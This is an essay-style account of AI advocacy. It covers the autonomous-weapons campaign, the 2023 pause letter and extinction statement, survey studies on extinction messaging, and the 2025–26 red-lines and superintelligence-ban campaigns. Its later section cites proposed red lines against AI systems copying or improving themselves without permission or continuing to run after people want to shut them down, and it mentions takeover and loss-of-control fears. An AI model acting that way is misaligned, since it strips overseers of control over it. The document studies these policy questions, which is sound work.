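For example, if 50,000 soldiers would die and a nuclear war would kill one billion people, the break-even rise is 50,000 divided by one billion, or 0.005 percentage points. The machines would therefore do more harm than good if they caused more than one extra nuclear war in every 20,000 such conflicts. If they raised the risk by a full percentage point, they would cause ten million deaths on average while saving 50,000 soldiers.

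Aguirre's post instead gives the difference as (q − p)(M − N), which does not follow from his own terms. By that formula, any rise in risk, however small, would outweigh any number of soldiers saved, as long as a nuclear war would kill more people than the original war. The error makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, but the correct break-even point is so low that his conclusion hardly changes.

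Bogosian mostly attacked the numbers in the calculation. Aguirre had cited estimates that a nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people and had a 0.5 to 20 per cent chance of happening in the next few decades. If autonomous weapons made such a war a tenth more likely, the expected death toll would be between 500,000 and about 150 million. Bogosian thought the average was nearer the bottom of this range. Assuming four billion deaths and a 10 per cent chance of war, he arrived at 40 million, but admitted that this made little difference.

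Bogosian then estimated that automation would save about 650,000 lives over three decades if it prevented a quarter of the roughly 87,000 deaths a year in wars involving states. That is far fewer than 40 million, so he had to argue that a tenth was much too large an increase in the risk. But by his own figures, with four billion lives at stake, a rise of only about 0.016 percentage points would cancel out the lives saved. He eventually agreed that the risk of nuclear escalation was "much more important than some of these direct impacts".

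His better objection was that autonomous weapons might not raise the risk at all. If two countries' robots destroy each other in a border clash, no families grieve, and one government can pay the other for the damage. Leaders may therefore find it easier to back down than if soldiers had died. Aguirre's method counts a small fall in risk as much as an equal rise, so if machines lowered the chance of nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points, that would save as many lives as keeping the 50,000 soldiers out of the fighting.

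The dispute depends on whether machines make escalation more or less likely, and neither side had good evidence about that. A commenter on Bogosian's first post had compared autonomous weapons to the trading programs that made the American stock market fall by about 10 per cent within minutes in 2010. Bogosian replied in 2019 that such crashes often don't cause recessions, and that brief firefights between machines would often not cause wars either. Both comparisons are reasonable, but people can halt trading in a market, whereas two armies on the edge of war may have nobody they would both obey.

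Events since 2020 don't settle the question. No autonomous weapon is known to have started a war by itself, but these weapons have appeared mainly in wars that people had already started. A few years without such a case cannot rule out a change as small as 0.005 percentage points.

Aguirre's calculation also fits his proposed treaty poorly. He wanted governments to start by banning weapons like the drones in *Slaughterbots*, which are easy to abuse and have relatively little military value to major powers. But the weapons most likely to start a war between those powers are larger systems used against a rival's forces, and he expected a treaty to allow many of these. He did suggest that the weapons that remained legal be subject to rules on human control and on tracing attacks, and if his calculation is right, those rules matter more than the ban.

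### The objections on LessWrong

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who helped run LessWrong, worried that the weapons campaign might harm later efforts on AGI. Pace expected a treaty to do little about either military AI or AGI, while using up the goodwill that countries and companies had for global rules. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was limited in this way. His intuition was that each agreement would make the next one easier, though he allowed that governments might have limited political capital.

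Pace explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If governments imposed a costly and pointless rule on military AI, companies would expect more of the same and resist sensible rules later. Nobody can test this, because there has been no treaty. The campaign evidently did not turn companies against all safety commitments, since 16 of them made some in Seoul in 2024. But those commitments were voluntary, so they are weak evidence of how companies would react to a binding rule.

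Pace also thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from people working on science and engineering or on profitable services, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. Aguirre agreed that this was quite possible and said that the weapons work would then be less relevant, and work at places like the OECD more relevant. He thought it sensible to prepare for both possibilities.

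Commerce has so far been more important, as Pace suspected. The Pentagon buys general-purpose models from companies that developed them largely for other customers. Aguirre was also right to expect armies to become involved. In 2026 the American government threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. An AI treaty would have to cover both companies and armies, and diplomats who have negotiated only over weapons would have little practice negotiating rules for a company that trains a model and sells it to everyone.

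Pace's most practical objection was that campaigners should work out a usable proposal before they start campaigning. He doubted that governments could draw a clear line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. A rule requiring a human in the loop might achieve nothing, because someone could sit in an office and press "confirm" every time without understanding what the machine was doing. Aguirre answered that good ideas had emerged once experts were in a room together. He pointed to a "roadmapping exercise" in which specialists with very different views had sketched some recommendations.

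The talks in Geneva have partly confirmed Pace's doubts. Delegates have never agreed on a final definition, and in November 2026 they were still arguing over whether a new agreement should create rules or mainly clarify existing ones. On the last day someone proposed a "framework protocol", and Løvold reports that nobody seemed to know what that was. But the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to any negotiations, so even an excellent draft would not have been enough.

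Some advocates of an AI treaty have since started with the details, as Pace recommended. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker drawing on research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of an AI takeover, proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training. He used earlier arms control agreements as analogies and discussed how inspectors might tell dangerous AI work from harmless work, which he admitted would be difficult. His attention to inspections could reflect a lesson from the failure in Geneva, but anyone who had studied nuclear treaties would also have thought about them.

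Habryka objected more broadly that most new regulation does more harm than good, and that FLI's material assumed, without showing it, that some law on autonomous weapons would be useful. He also disliked the "satirical videos and dramatic presentation". He thought that people who wanted rules on AGI would one day need others to trust their judgement, and that they would lose that trust if they had earlier demanded bad or unnecessary rules on weapons.

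Aguirre replied that armies would adopt some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not FLI took part, and that some good policies, such as giving up a weapon of mass destruction, make more sense when other countries do the same. He also thought Habryka was comparing the treaty with the wrong things. He argued that it would be less like ordinary business regulation than like the agreements on biological weapons and outer space, which had made the world safer and left the biotechnology and space industries healthy.

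Habryka doubted that the space treaty had been good for industry, saying it discouraged private companies by making it unclear what they could own on the Moon or on asteroids. Another commenter defended the treaty as a remarkable achievement for 1967 and blamed later governments for failing to update it. Habryka answered that laws are much harder to repeal than to pass, so such failures are predictable and the people who propose a law share responsibility for them. The difficulty of changing laws is a serious problem for an AI treaty, because AI changes much faster than space travel did, and a limit that seems sensible when written may be useless or harmful ten years later.

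There is little evidence that the weapons campaign lost FLI the trust it needed. Its film irritated Paul Scharre and some diplomats, and it did not reassure Habryka. But prominent AI researchers signed FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause, so FLI had kept its reputation among at least some of the people it most needed. It is harder to know whether officials in Washington have listened to FLI less on superintelligence because of its work on weapons. Aguirre had heard people warn of this in 2020 and called the idea "terribly misguided", because he thought a treaty would make the United States safer.

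### Trager's alternative

In 2022 the political scientist Robert Trager proposed that governments try to stop autonomous weapons from spreading before trying to ban them. He was replying in *Issues in Science and Technology* to Russell (2022), who wanted a ban. Russell had spent more than a decade working on ways to verify the nuclear test-ban treaty.

Trager thought that major powers had accepted the ban on biological weapons because they had nuclear weapons, which they considered more effective for the same purpose. The Soviet Union then broke the treaty with a large secret programme, but this did not greatly endanger the other members, who still had their nuclear weapons. Inspections did not solve the problem of cheating either, because major powers had accepted only fairly unintrusive ones and relied on them only where missing a violation would not matter much.

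Autonomous weapons will probably be able to do things no other weapon can, so Trager did not expect major powers to give them up. Smaller powers would not either if they feared their rivals would cheat. He therefore recommended nonproliferation, which means keeping a technology from reaching more countries and groups, especially in its most advanced forms. Norms against using the weapons could follow. He thought this had happened with nuclear weapons, and that the 2017 treaty banning them might not exist if governments had not first limited their spread.

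If Trager is right that governments gave up biological weapons because they could do without them, that case is a poor model for Aguirre's purpose. A treaty that banned only tiny drones of little value to major powers would be a poor model for the same reason. It might prevent massacres, but it would not show that governments can give up something they badly want, as many of them will want AGI. Aguirre had told Bogosian that an agreement on internet connections would prove little because the stakes were low, and an easy agreement on weapons would have much the same defect.

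Trager predicted that the CCW would produce no agreement in the foreseeable future, and so far he has been right. His own proposal has not done well either. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, but anyone can buy the parts for a small autonomous drone. Resellers already supply Russia with the kind of computer found in one of its autonomous drones. Trager warned that nonproliferation might fail, and that major powers would have to offer security guarantees to countries that gave up a means of defence.

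Nonproliferation would probably work better for the most advanced AI than for small drones, because so few companies can build such AI. If it worked, it would reduce the danger of misuse by keeping the technology away from terrorists and most governments. But the leading developers could continue building it, and a takeover could still begin with one of their systems.

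## The 2023 letters that named extinction

In March 2023 FLI asked the leading AI laboratories to stop their most ambitious work for six months. In May the heads of three of these laboratories signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, about the risk of human extinction. FLI had left this risk out of its 2015 letter on autonomous weapons.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

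The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month. The pause was to be public, verifiable and at least six months long. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. FLI wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. It also asked for new regulators, audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic.

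FLI justified this with four questions. Should people let machines flood them with propaganda? Should they automate all the jobs? Should they develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they "risk loss of control of our civilization"? FLI was plainly warning about takeover as well as more familiar harms, although the letter does not use the word "extinction".

The Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement, given in full in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They named extinction but did not say how AI might cause it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was more specific in the press release, warning that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence".

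| | Weapons letter, July 2015 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 437 words | Just under 600 words | 22 words |
| **Request** | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| **Addressee** | Governments, during UN talks | AI laboratories, then governments | Nobody in particular |
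| **Signatories** | Russell, Hawking, Musk, Wozniak, Hassabis, Bengio, LeCun | Russell, Bengio, Musk, Wozniak, the physicist John Hopfield | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| **Dangers named** | An arms race, terrorism, oppression, ethnic killing | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control to nonhuman minds | Extinction |

Both organisations kept the 2015 method of publishing a short text signed by eminent scientists. The biggest change was whom they asked to act. The weapons letter asked governments to restrain armies, which required no sacrifice from most of its signatories. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now asked AI companies to interrupt their main business. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability".

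Neither text mentions the United Nations. FLI went to the companies first, which avoided the consensus rule that had held up the weapons talks. But it faced a similar problem, because any company that kept training would give the others a reason to continue. FLI hoped a joint public commitment would ease this pressure. No pause followed, and in September Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives were in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

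The extinction statement did not ask anyone to stop anything, which helps to explain why Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. None of them is on the pause letter's list of prominent signatories, although three DeepMind researchers are. FLI's letter of January 2015, which only asked for more research, had also attracted people who would probably not have agreed to anything stronger.

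Hendrycks told the New York Times that he kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The Center also wanted to make the subject respectable. It wrote in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, it said it hoped to bring the danger further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme. The 2023 signatories lent their reputations to a fear that many colleagues had dismissed, whereas those in 2015 had spoken up partly to protect AI's reputation.

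The Center had gathered support from experts who disagreed about the details, but its statement was so brief that readers had to guess how AI might cause extinction. Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at Bath, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that it gave "not a single indication" of a specific scenario. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a roboticist at Surrey, thought the Center was mainly warning about malicious or neglectful use of AI. But *AI as Normal Technology* (2023), a critical newsletter, took the wording to imply "an autonomous rogue agent" and objected that it neglected people who misuse AI.

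### Why the organisers spoke openly

In its FAQ, FLI pointed to the state of the technology to explain the new letter. It assumed that AGI was "possible and sooner than many expected", and said that current systems could already compete with people at a wide variety of tasks. FLI did not say that its silence about superintelligence in 2015 had been a mistake, or that the weapons campaign had taught it to speak more openly.

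In its FAQ about the letter, FLI cited a precedent from biology. Scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and at the 1975 Asilomar conference they agreed on rules for continuing safely. A footnote to the letter lists more precedents, including human cloning. The FAQ mentions FLI's work on autonomous weapons only as one of several examples meant to show that FLI cared about AI's present harms.

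The strongest evidence of influence, an advocate's own statement, is therefore missing, but there is plenty of the next strongest, which is the same people using the same method again. FLI's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, among others. Tegmark, Musk and Wozniak signed again, as did Emilia Javorsky, who had led FLI's work on weapons. FLI had almost certainly learned from the weapons letter how to run an open letter, but that does not explain why it now wrote about AI takeover.

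A change in the scientists' views is a better explanation. In 2015 Bengio thought fear of AI was largely irrelevant and bad for the field. By 2023 he was advising FLI on the letter and was one of its most prominent signatories, so FLI could name the danger without losing his support. But this is an inference from the order of events, and FLI might have written much the same letter without him.

The evidence that the weapons campaign influenced the Center for AI Safety is weaker. The Center's statement shared some signatories with the weapons letter, but Hendrycks compared AI to nuclear weapons, saying that people needed "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having" before the first atomic bomb. The Center could also have copied FLI's pause letter of two months earlier, and it may have learned from FLI's mistakes. Pranksters had added false names to the pause letter after someone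 shared it too early. The Center confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, though any careful organiser might have done the same.

### The quarrel over present harms

FLI cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots", to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" endangers society. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, and had proposed them in their own paper. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

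They also objected to FLI itself. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they called it a "longtermist organization", meaning one that gives great weight to the distant future, and associated it with a vision of people colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

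This quarrel was partly about what AI can do. The four authors considered powerful digital minds imaginary. AI models have since matched or beaten experts at many intellectual tasks, which weakens this objection, though a system can be capable without having a mind.

Another part of the criticism was about blame, and it does not depend on how capable the models are. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, says in its summary that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations". Talking about what AI might do to humanity may let the companies that build and sell it escape responsibility. Human Rights Watch had made a related argument in 2012, when it warned that victims of autonomous weapons would struggle to hold anyone accountable. FLI could fairly reply that it wanted to make developers liable for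 harm, and that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

The extinction statement greatly increased suspicion of the companies. Company heads were now warning about a technology they were racing to build, whereas most of the researchers who warned against autonomous weapons in 2015 did not want to build them. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*). Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told the Science Media Centre that such claims diverted attention from the companies' own decisions while governments were drafting rules. An essay in Scientific American listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat.

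The charge of self-interest is plausible, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it. But the charge explains little about Hinton, Bengio or Russell, who were not running AI companies. Even a self-interested person could be right about the risk, because whether AI could cause extinction depends on the technology.

FLI answered that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges", and some people outside the quarrel agreed. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, cited a working group of experts who thought that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. In October 2023 FLI wrote a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. FLI's list of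 open letters gives its title, which is about addressing "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". The reaction to the pause letter may have taught FLI to mention both, though it had already claimed to care about both.

### The disarmament groups and the old coalition

Stop Killer Robots does not appear to have taken an official position on either text. It was occupied with its own campaign for a treaty. According to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), it contacted representatives of 171 states to win votes for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

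People who had worked on the campaign reacted differently. Peter Asaro, whom Stop Killer Robots named as its vice-chair in 2024, signed the pause letter. Noel Sharkey, who had called for international rules on robot weapons since 2007, rejected the extinction statement. He told the Science Media Centre that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one", and that looking for risks that might never exist distracted from systems that were already inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour. The two men may disagree less than this suggests, because they were responding to different texts. FLI's letter mentioned propaganda and jobs, whereas the Center's statement mentioned only extinction.

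In 2023, people describing the factions in the AI debate could group killer robots with present harms. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described "reformers" who worried about racist policing, sexist hiring and, "someday, killer robots". FLI also listed "weaponization" among AI's present harms. Ten years earlier, opponents of the campaign against these weapons had dismissed them as science fiction. By 2023, the campaigners could side with people who made the same complaint about others in the AI debate.

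That probably gave disarmament groups a reason to avoid the subject of extinction, since they had spent years trying to keep the Terminator out of the debate. In October 2024 the French directors of Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, with another disarmament advocate, asked France to support weapons talks in the General Assembly. They began with the Nobel Prize that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had just won for their work on AI, and said both scientists wanted rules on autonomous weapons. Hinton had signed the extinction statement and Hopfield the pause letter, but they mentioned neither (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The groups cited the scientists as authorities on weapons and left out their other fears, much as FLI had in 2015.

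The campaign's language has changed little since. In October 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted to preserve human control over force and counter digital dehumanisation. In 2026 the campaign cited the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to catastrophe, but only because the scientists who set it had named autonomous weapons and military AI among their reasons for the clock's setting.

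The AI researchers also split. Russell and Bengio supported a weapons ban and both 2023 texts. Yann LeCun had signed the weapons letter with them, but by 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta. The Center for AI Safety reported that Meta's leaders had not signed its statement.

Cooperation on weapons nevertheless continued after the split. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), it co-sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 with six governments, the Red Cross and others, where ministers called for treaty negotiations. The 2015 coalition could survive the argument because supporting a weapons treaty had never required anyone to believe that AI could cause extinction. For the same reason, FLI could not assume its old partners would join when it began to campaign on extinction.

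### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Many critics of the 2023 texts said that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

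Participants read either five news headlines with their opening lines or none. Each group that read headlines saw only one subject: AI as a threat to human existence, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

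The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the scale, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
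| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most ratings of immediate harm rose slightly or barely moved, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so chance is a likely explanation. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

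The result is strong evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about attention, because people can give every danger a higher rating at once. Someone who rates both dangers highly may still read about only one, or donate to only one cause. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to one short session, whereas critics worried about years of news coverage.

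### Whether warnings of extinction persuade people

Longer texts can change people's views of AI quickly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. Among the 97 who passed a reading test, opinions of AI's effect on society worsened and confidence that testing could make AI safe fell.

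Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change in opinion than no change. The factor was 147,324 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. A larger factor means stronger evidence that opinions changed, not a larger change. The result was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, the central claim of people who fear a takeover.

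The study of the packet had no comparison group, so the only evidence is each reader's answers before and after. The questions about safety testing and loss of control were also different the second time, and people may have found the new ones easier or harder to agree with. The finding about AI's effect on society is more reliable.

In the main part of the study, 718 other people read neutral articles about AI. Half the articles used human-like language, for example about how models "think", and half avoided it. The wording made little or no difference. Carpenter had found much the same in 2013 when she compared "killer robots" with drier names. Advocates on both subjects have probably worried too much about vocabulary, at least when it comes to the public's first reaction.

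A live event produced a larger shift. In March 2026 people at Harvard attended a talk and debate about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 attendees before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

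The attendees had chosen to come, and 93 per cent of them already thought the risk should be a global priority. The event may therefore show only that newcomers who are open to the argument find it convincing when they hear it at length. That is still useful to campaigners, who need recruits as well as majority public support.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would not only persuade Americans but get them to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so they saw each message about three times on average.

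Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This gives some support to FLI's 2015 decision to warn about misuse, although Trippenbach and colleagues asked about such weapons in general, ten years later and in one country.

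The method forces people to choose, which addresses one of the objections to Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales. But it shows only which messages people prefer. The lowest-ranked theme might still move many people, and nobody in the survey had to sign or write anything. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which favours campaigning on everyday harms, so a test by someone with no stake in the answer would help.

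According to Trippenbach and colleagues, internet searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023 but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine a danger they have never experienced, but they note that nobody has tested these explanations for AI.

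They recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children, then use public anger to win rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that would also help against catastrophes. FLI has done some of this. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners.

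The plan resembles Aguirre's hope that a treaty on autonomous weapons would prepare governments for AGI, and it could fail in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. They want campaigners to present each everyday harm as evidence that governments need to regulate AI as a whole, whereas FLI's weapons letter asked only for a ban on weapons.

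### What the experiments cannot show about governments

The people in these studies do not decide what governments work on. They can take two dangers seriously without neglecting either, but a minister has limited staff and time, and a diplomat follows instructions from home. The distraction argument is more worrying when applied to ministers and diplomats. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

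Public opinion is an especially poor guide here, because most voters do not rank AI among the most important problems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on such issues. If so, a government could neglect AI's present harms even if the public was very worried about them.

There is little direct evidence on policy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that existential risk distracts from current harms "largely unsupported". It relies partly on earlier work, which found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms as interest in existential risk grew. Even so, attention to both could have grown while one took resources from the other.

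Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons when the two texts appeared, so the weapons offer a small test of whether talk of extinction drew attention away from other AI issues. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, debate on the weapons spread beyond the CCW in 2023. The UN Security Council also held its first session on AI that year, and Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. The General Assembly passed the resolution Stop Killer Robots had sought, and the CCW gave its experts a stronger mandate. Talk of extinction evidently did not push the weapons off the agenda, but nobody can say whether the talks would have moved faster without it.

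Some legislators resisted the warnings. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and thought they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee still accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks. Researchers would have to compare budgets, staffing and meeting agendas from before and after 2023 to find out whether other governments kept the same balance.

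## The treaty campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The two public warnings of 2023 did not ask for a treaty, but in the autumn of 2025 two campaigns called for prohibitions, as opponents of autonomous weapons had done a decade earlier. One called for governments to agree on "red lines" that nobody may cross with AI. The other, run by FLI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Researchers had meanwhile begun to draft the treaties that such campaigns would need.

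### The call for red lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a research centre that Stuart Russell founded, helped to organise it. Russell signed the call, as did Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. The new campaign therefore involved people who knew the weapons campaign well.

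The signatories warn that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment. They urge governments to agree on red lines and have them in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

The campaign began with about 200 prominent signatories, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. By mid-2026 it had more than 300, along with over 90 organisations. The signatories include former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Several leading Chinese researchers and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed, which is important because a treaty would also need the Chinese government's support.

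Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36, which led the fight against autonomous weapons, are not among the signatories of the call, though Peace Movement Aotearoa, from New Zealand, is. The three groups had also kept their distance from the warnings of 2023.

The text that people signed does not mention autonomous weapons, but the organisers include them among the examples of possible red lines in their answers to common questions. Some examples concern what people do with AI, such as using weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others concern what AI systems do, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without permission, or continuing to run when people have lost control and want to shut them down. The organisers thus group autonomous weapons with the loss of control over AI, two issues that FLI had kept separate in 2015.

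However, the organisers linked autonomous weapons and loss of control only loosely. They do not endorse any particular red line, so someone could sign the call and still oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. But they report that participants at all their workshops named the same six dangers, including these two.

The red lines call also uses "meaningful human control", the weapons campaign's best-known phrase. Article 36 had used it to mean control over each use of force. The call warns that it will become hard to exert meaningful human control over advanced AI in general, which is how George Dvorsky had read the phrase in 2015. The organisers do not say where they got the phrase. It had been common in UN debates for years, so they may have picked it up without thinking of weapons.

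They openly take a lesson from the landmine treaty. In their view, it and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons show that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" can produce binding rules even if the largest military powers refuse to join. They also cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the agreement that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer.

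These precedents do not include the long talks on autonomous weapons. The only recent event cited from that field is Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, after which more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their own companies to keep the same limits. Leaving out the talks makes red lines look easier to agree on than they are. The organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", but the states negotiating in Geneva agreed only to keep drafting.

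### The deadline of 2026

The campaign will miss its deadline. On 30 November 2026, a month before the deadline, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. By the middle of the year, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website, the organisers had spoken with diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries. This was a respectable start for a small campaign, but no government had accepted a red line because of it.

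The organisers' own plan could not have met the deadline either, because even if everything had gone well, negotiations would have begun at about the time the signatories wanted a working agreement. The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February, and that a UN meeting in Geneva would produce a fuller list in July. They hoped that by the end of the year, the General Assembly would invite states to negotiate, or a group of willing governments would start negotiations themselves.

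António Guterres had set the same deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. This is probably a coincidence, since the organisers of the red lines call say they chose their date because of how fast AI is progressing. They cite a forecast that AI systems would probably be able to copy themselves across the internet by 2027. The governments that mattered most had never accepted either deadline, so they lost nothing by ignoring them.

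### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support for it. The introduction lists dangers ranging from people becoming economically useless to loss of control and "even potential human extinction".

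FLI reused the method of its 2015 letter, and Russell, Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed again. The 2015 letter's authority had come mostly from AI researchers, but FLI now also wanted people from across the political spectrum. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. FLI asked in its newsletter who would have predicted that Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, would sign the same letter.

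The statement had more than 15,000 signatures by the end of the first day and later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The newsletter traced the statement back to the Center's own 2023 warning about extinction. This link is good evidence that advocates saw these letters as a series, but it does not show that the series began with the campaign against autonomous weapons.

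The statement has no deadline, and FLI did not say which governments should act or how. The blogger thezvi argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that such a statement need not ask for a particular policy. The statement's stated purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that each of them would know that the others agreed, and that the others knew it too. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have written the statement differently but signed because he did not want to quarrel over small differences.

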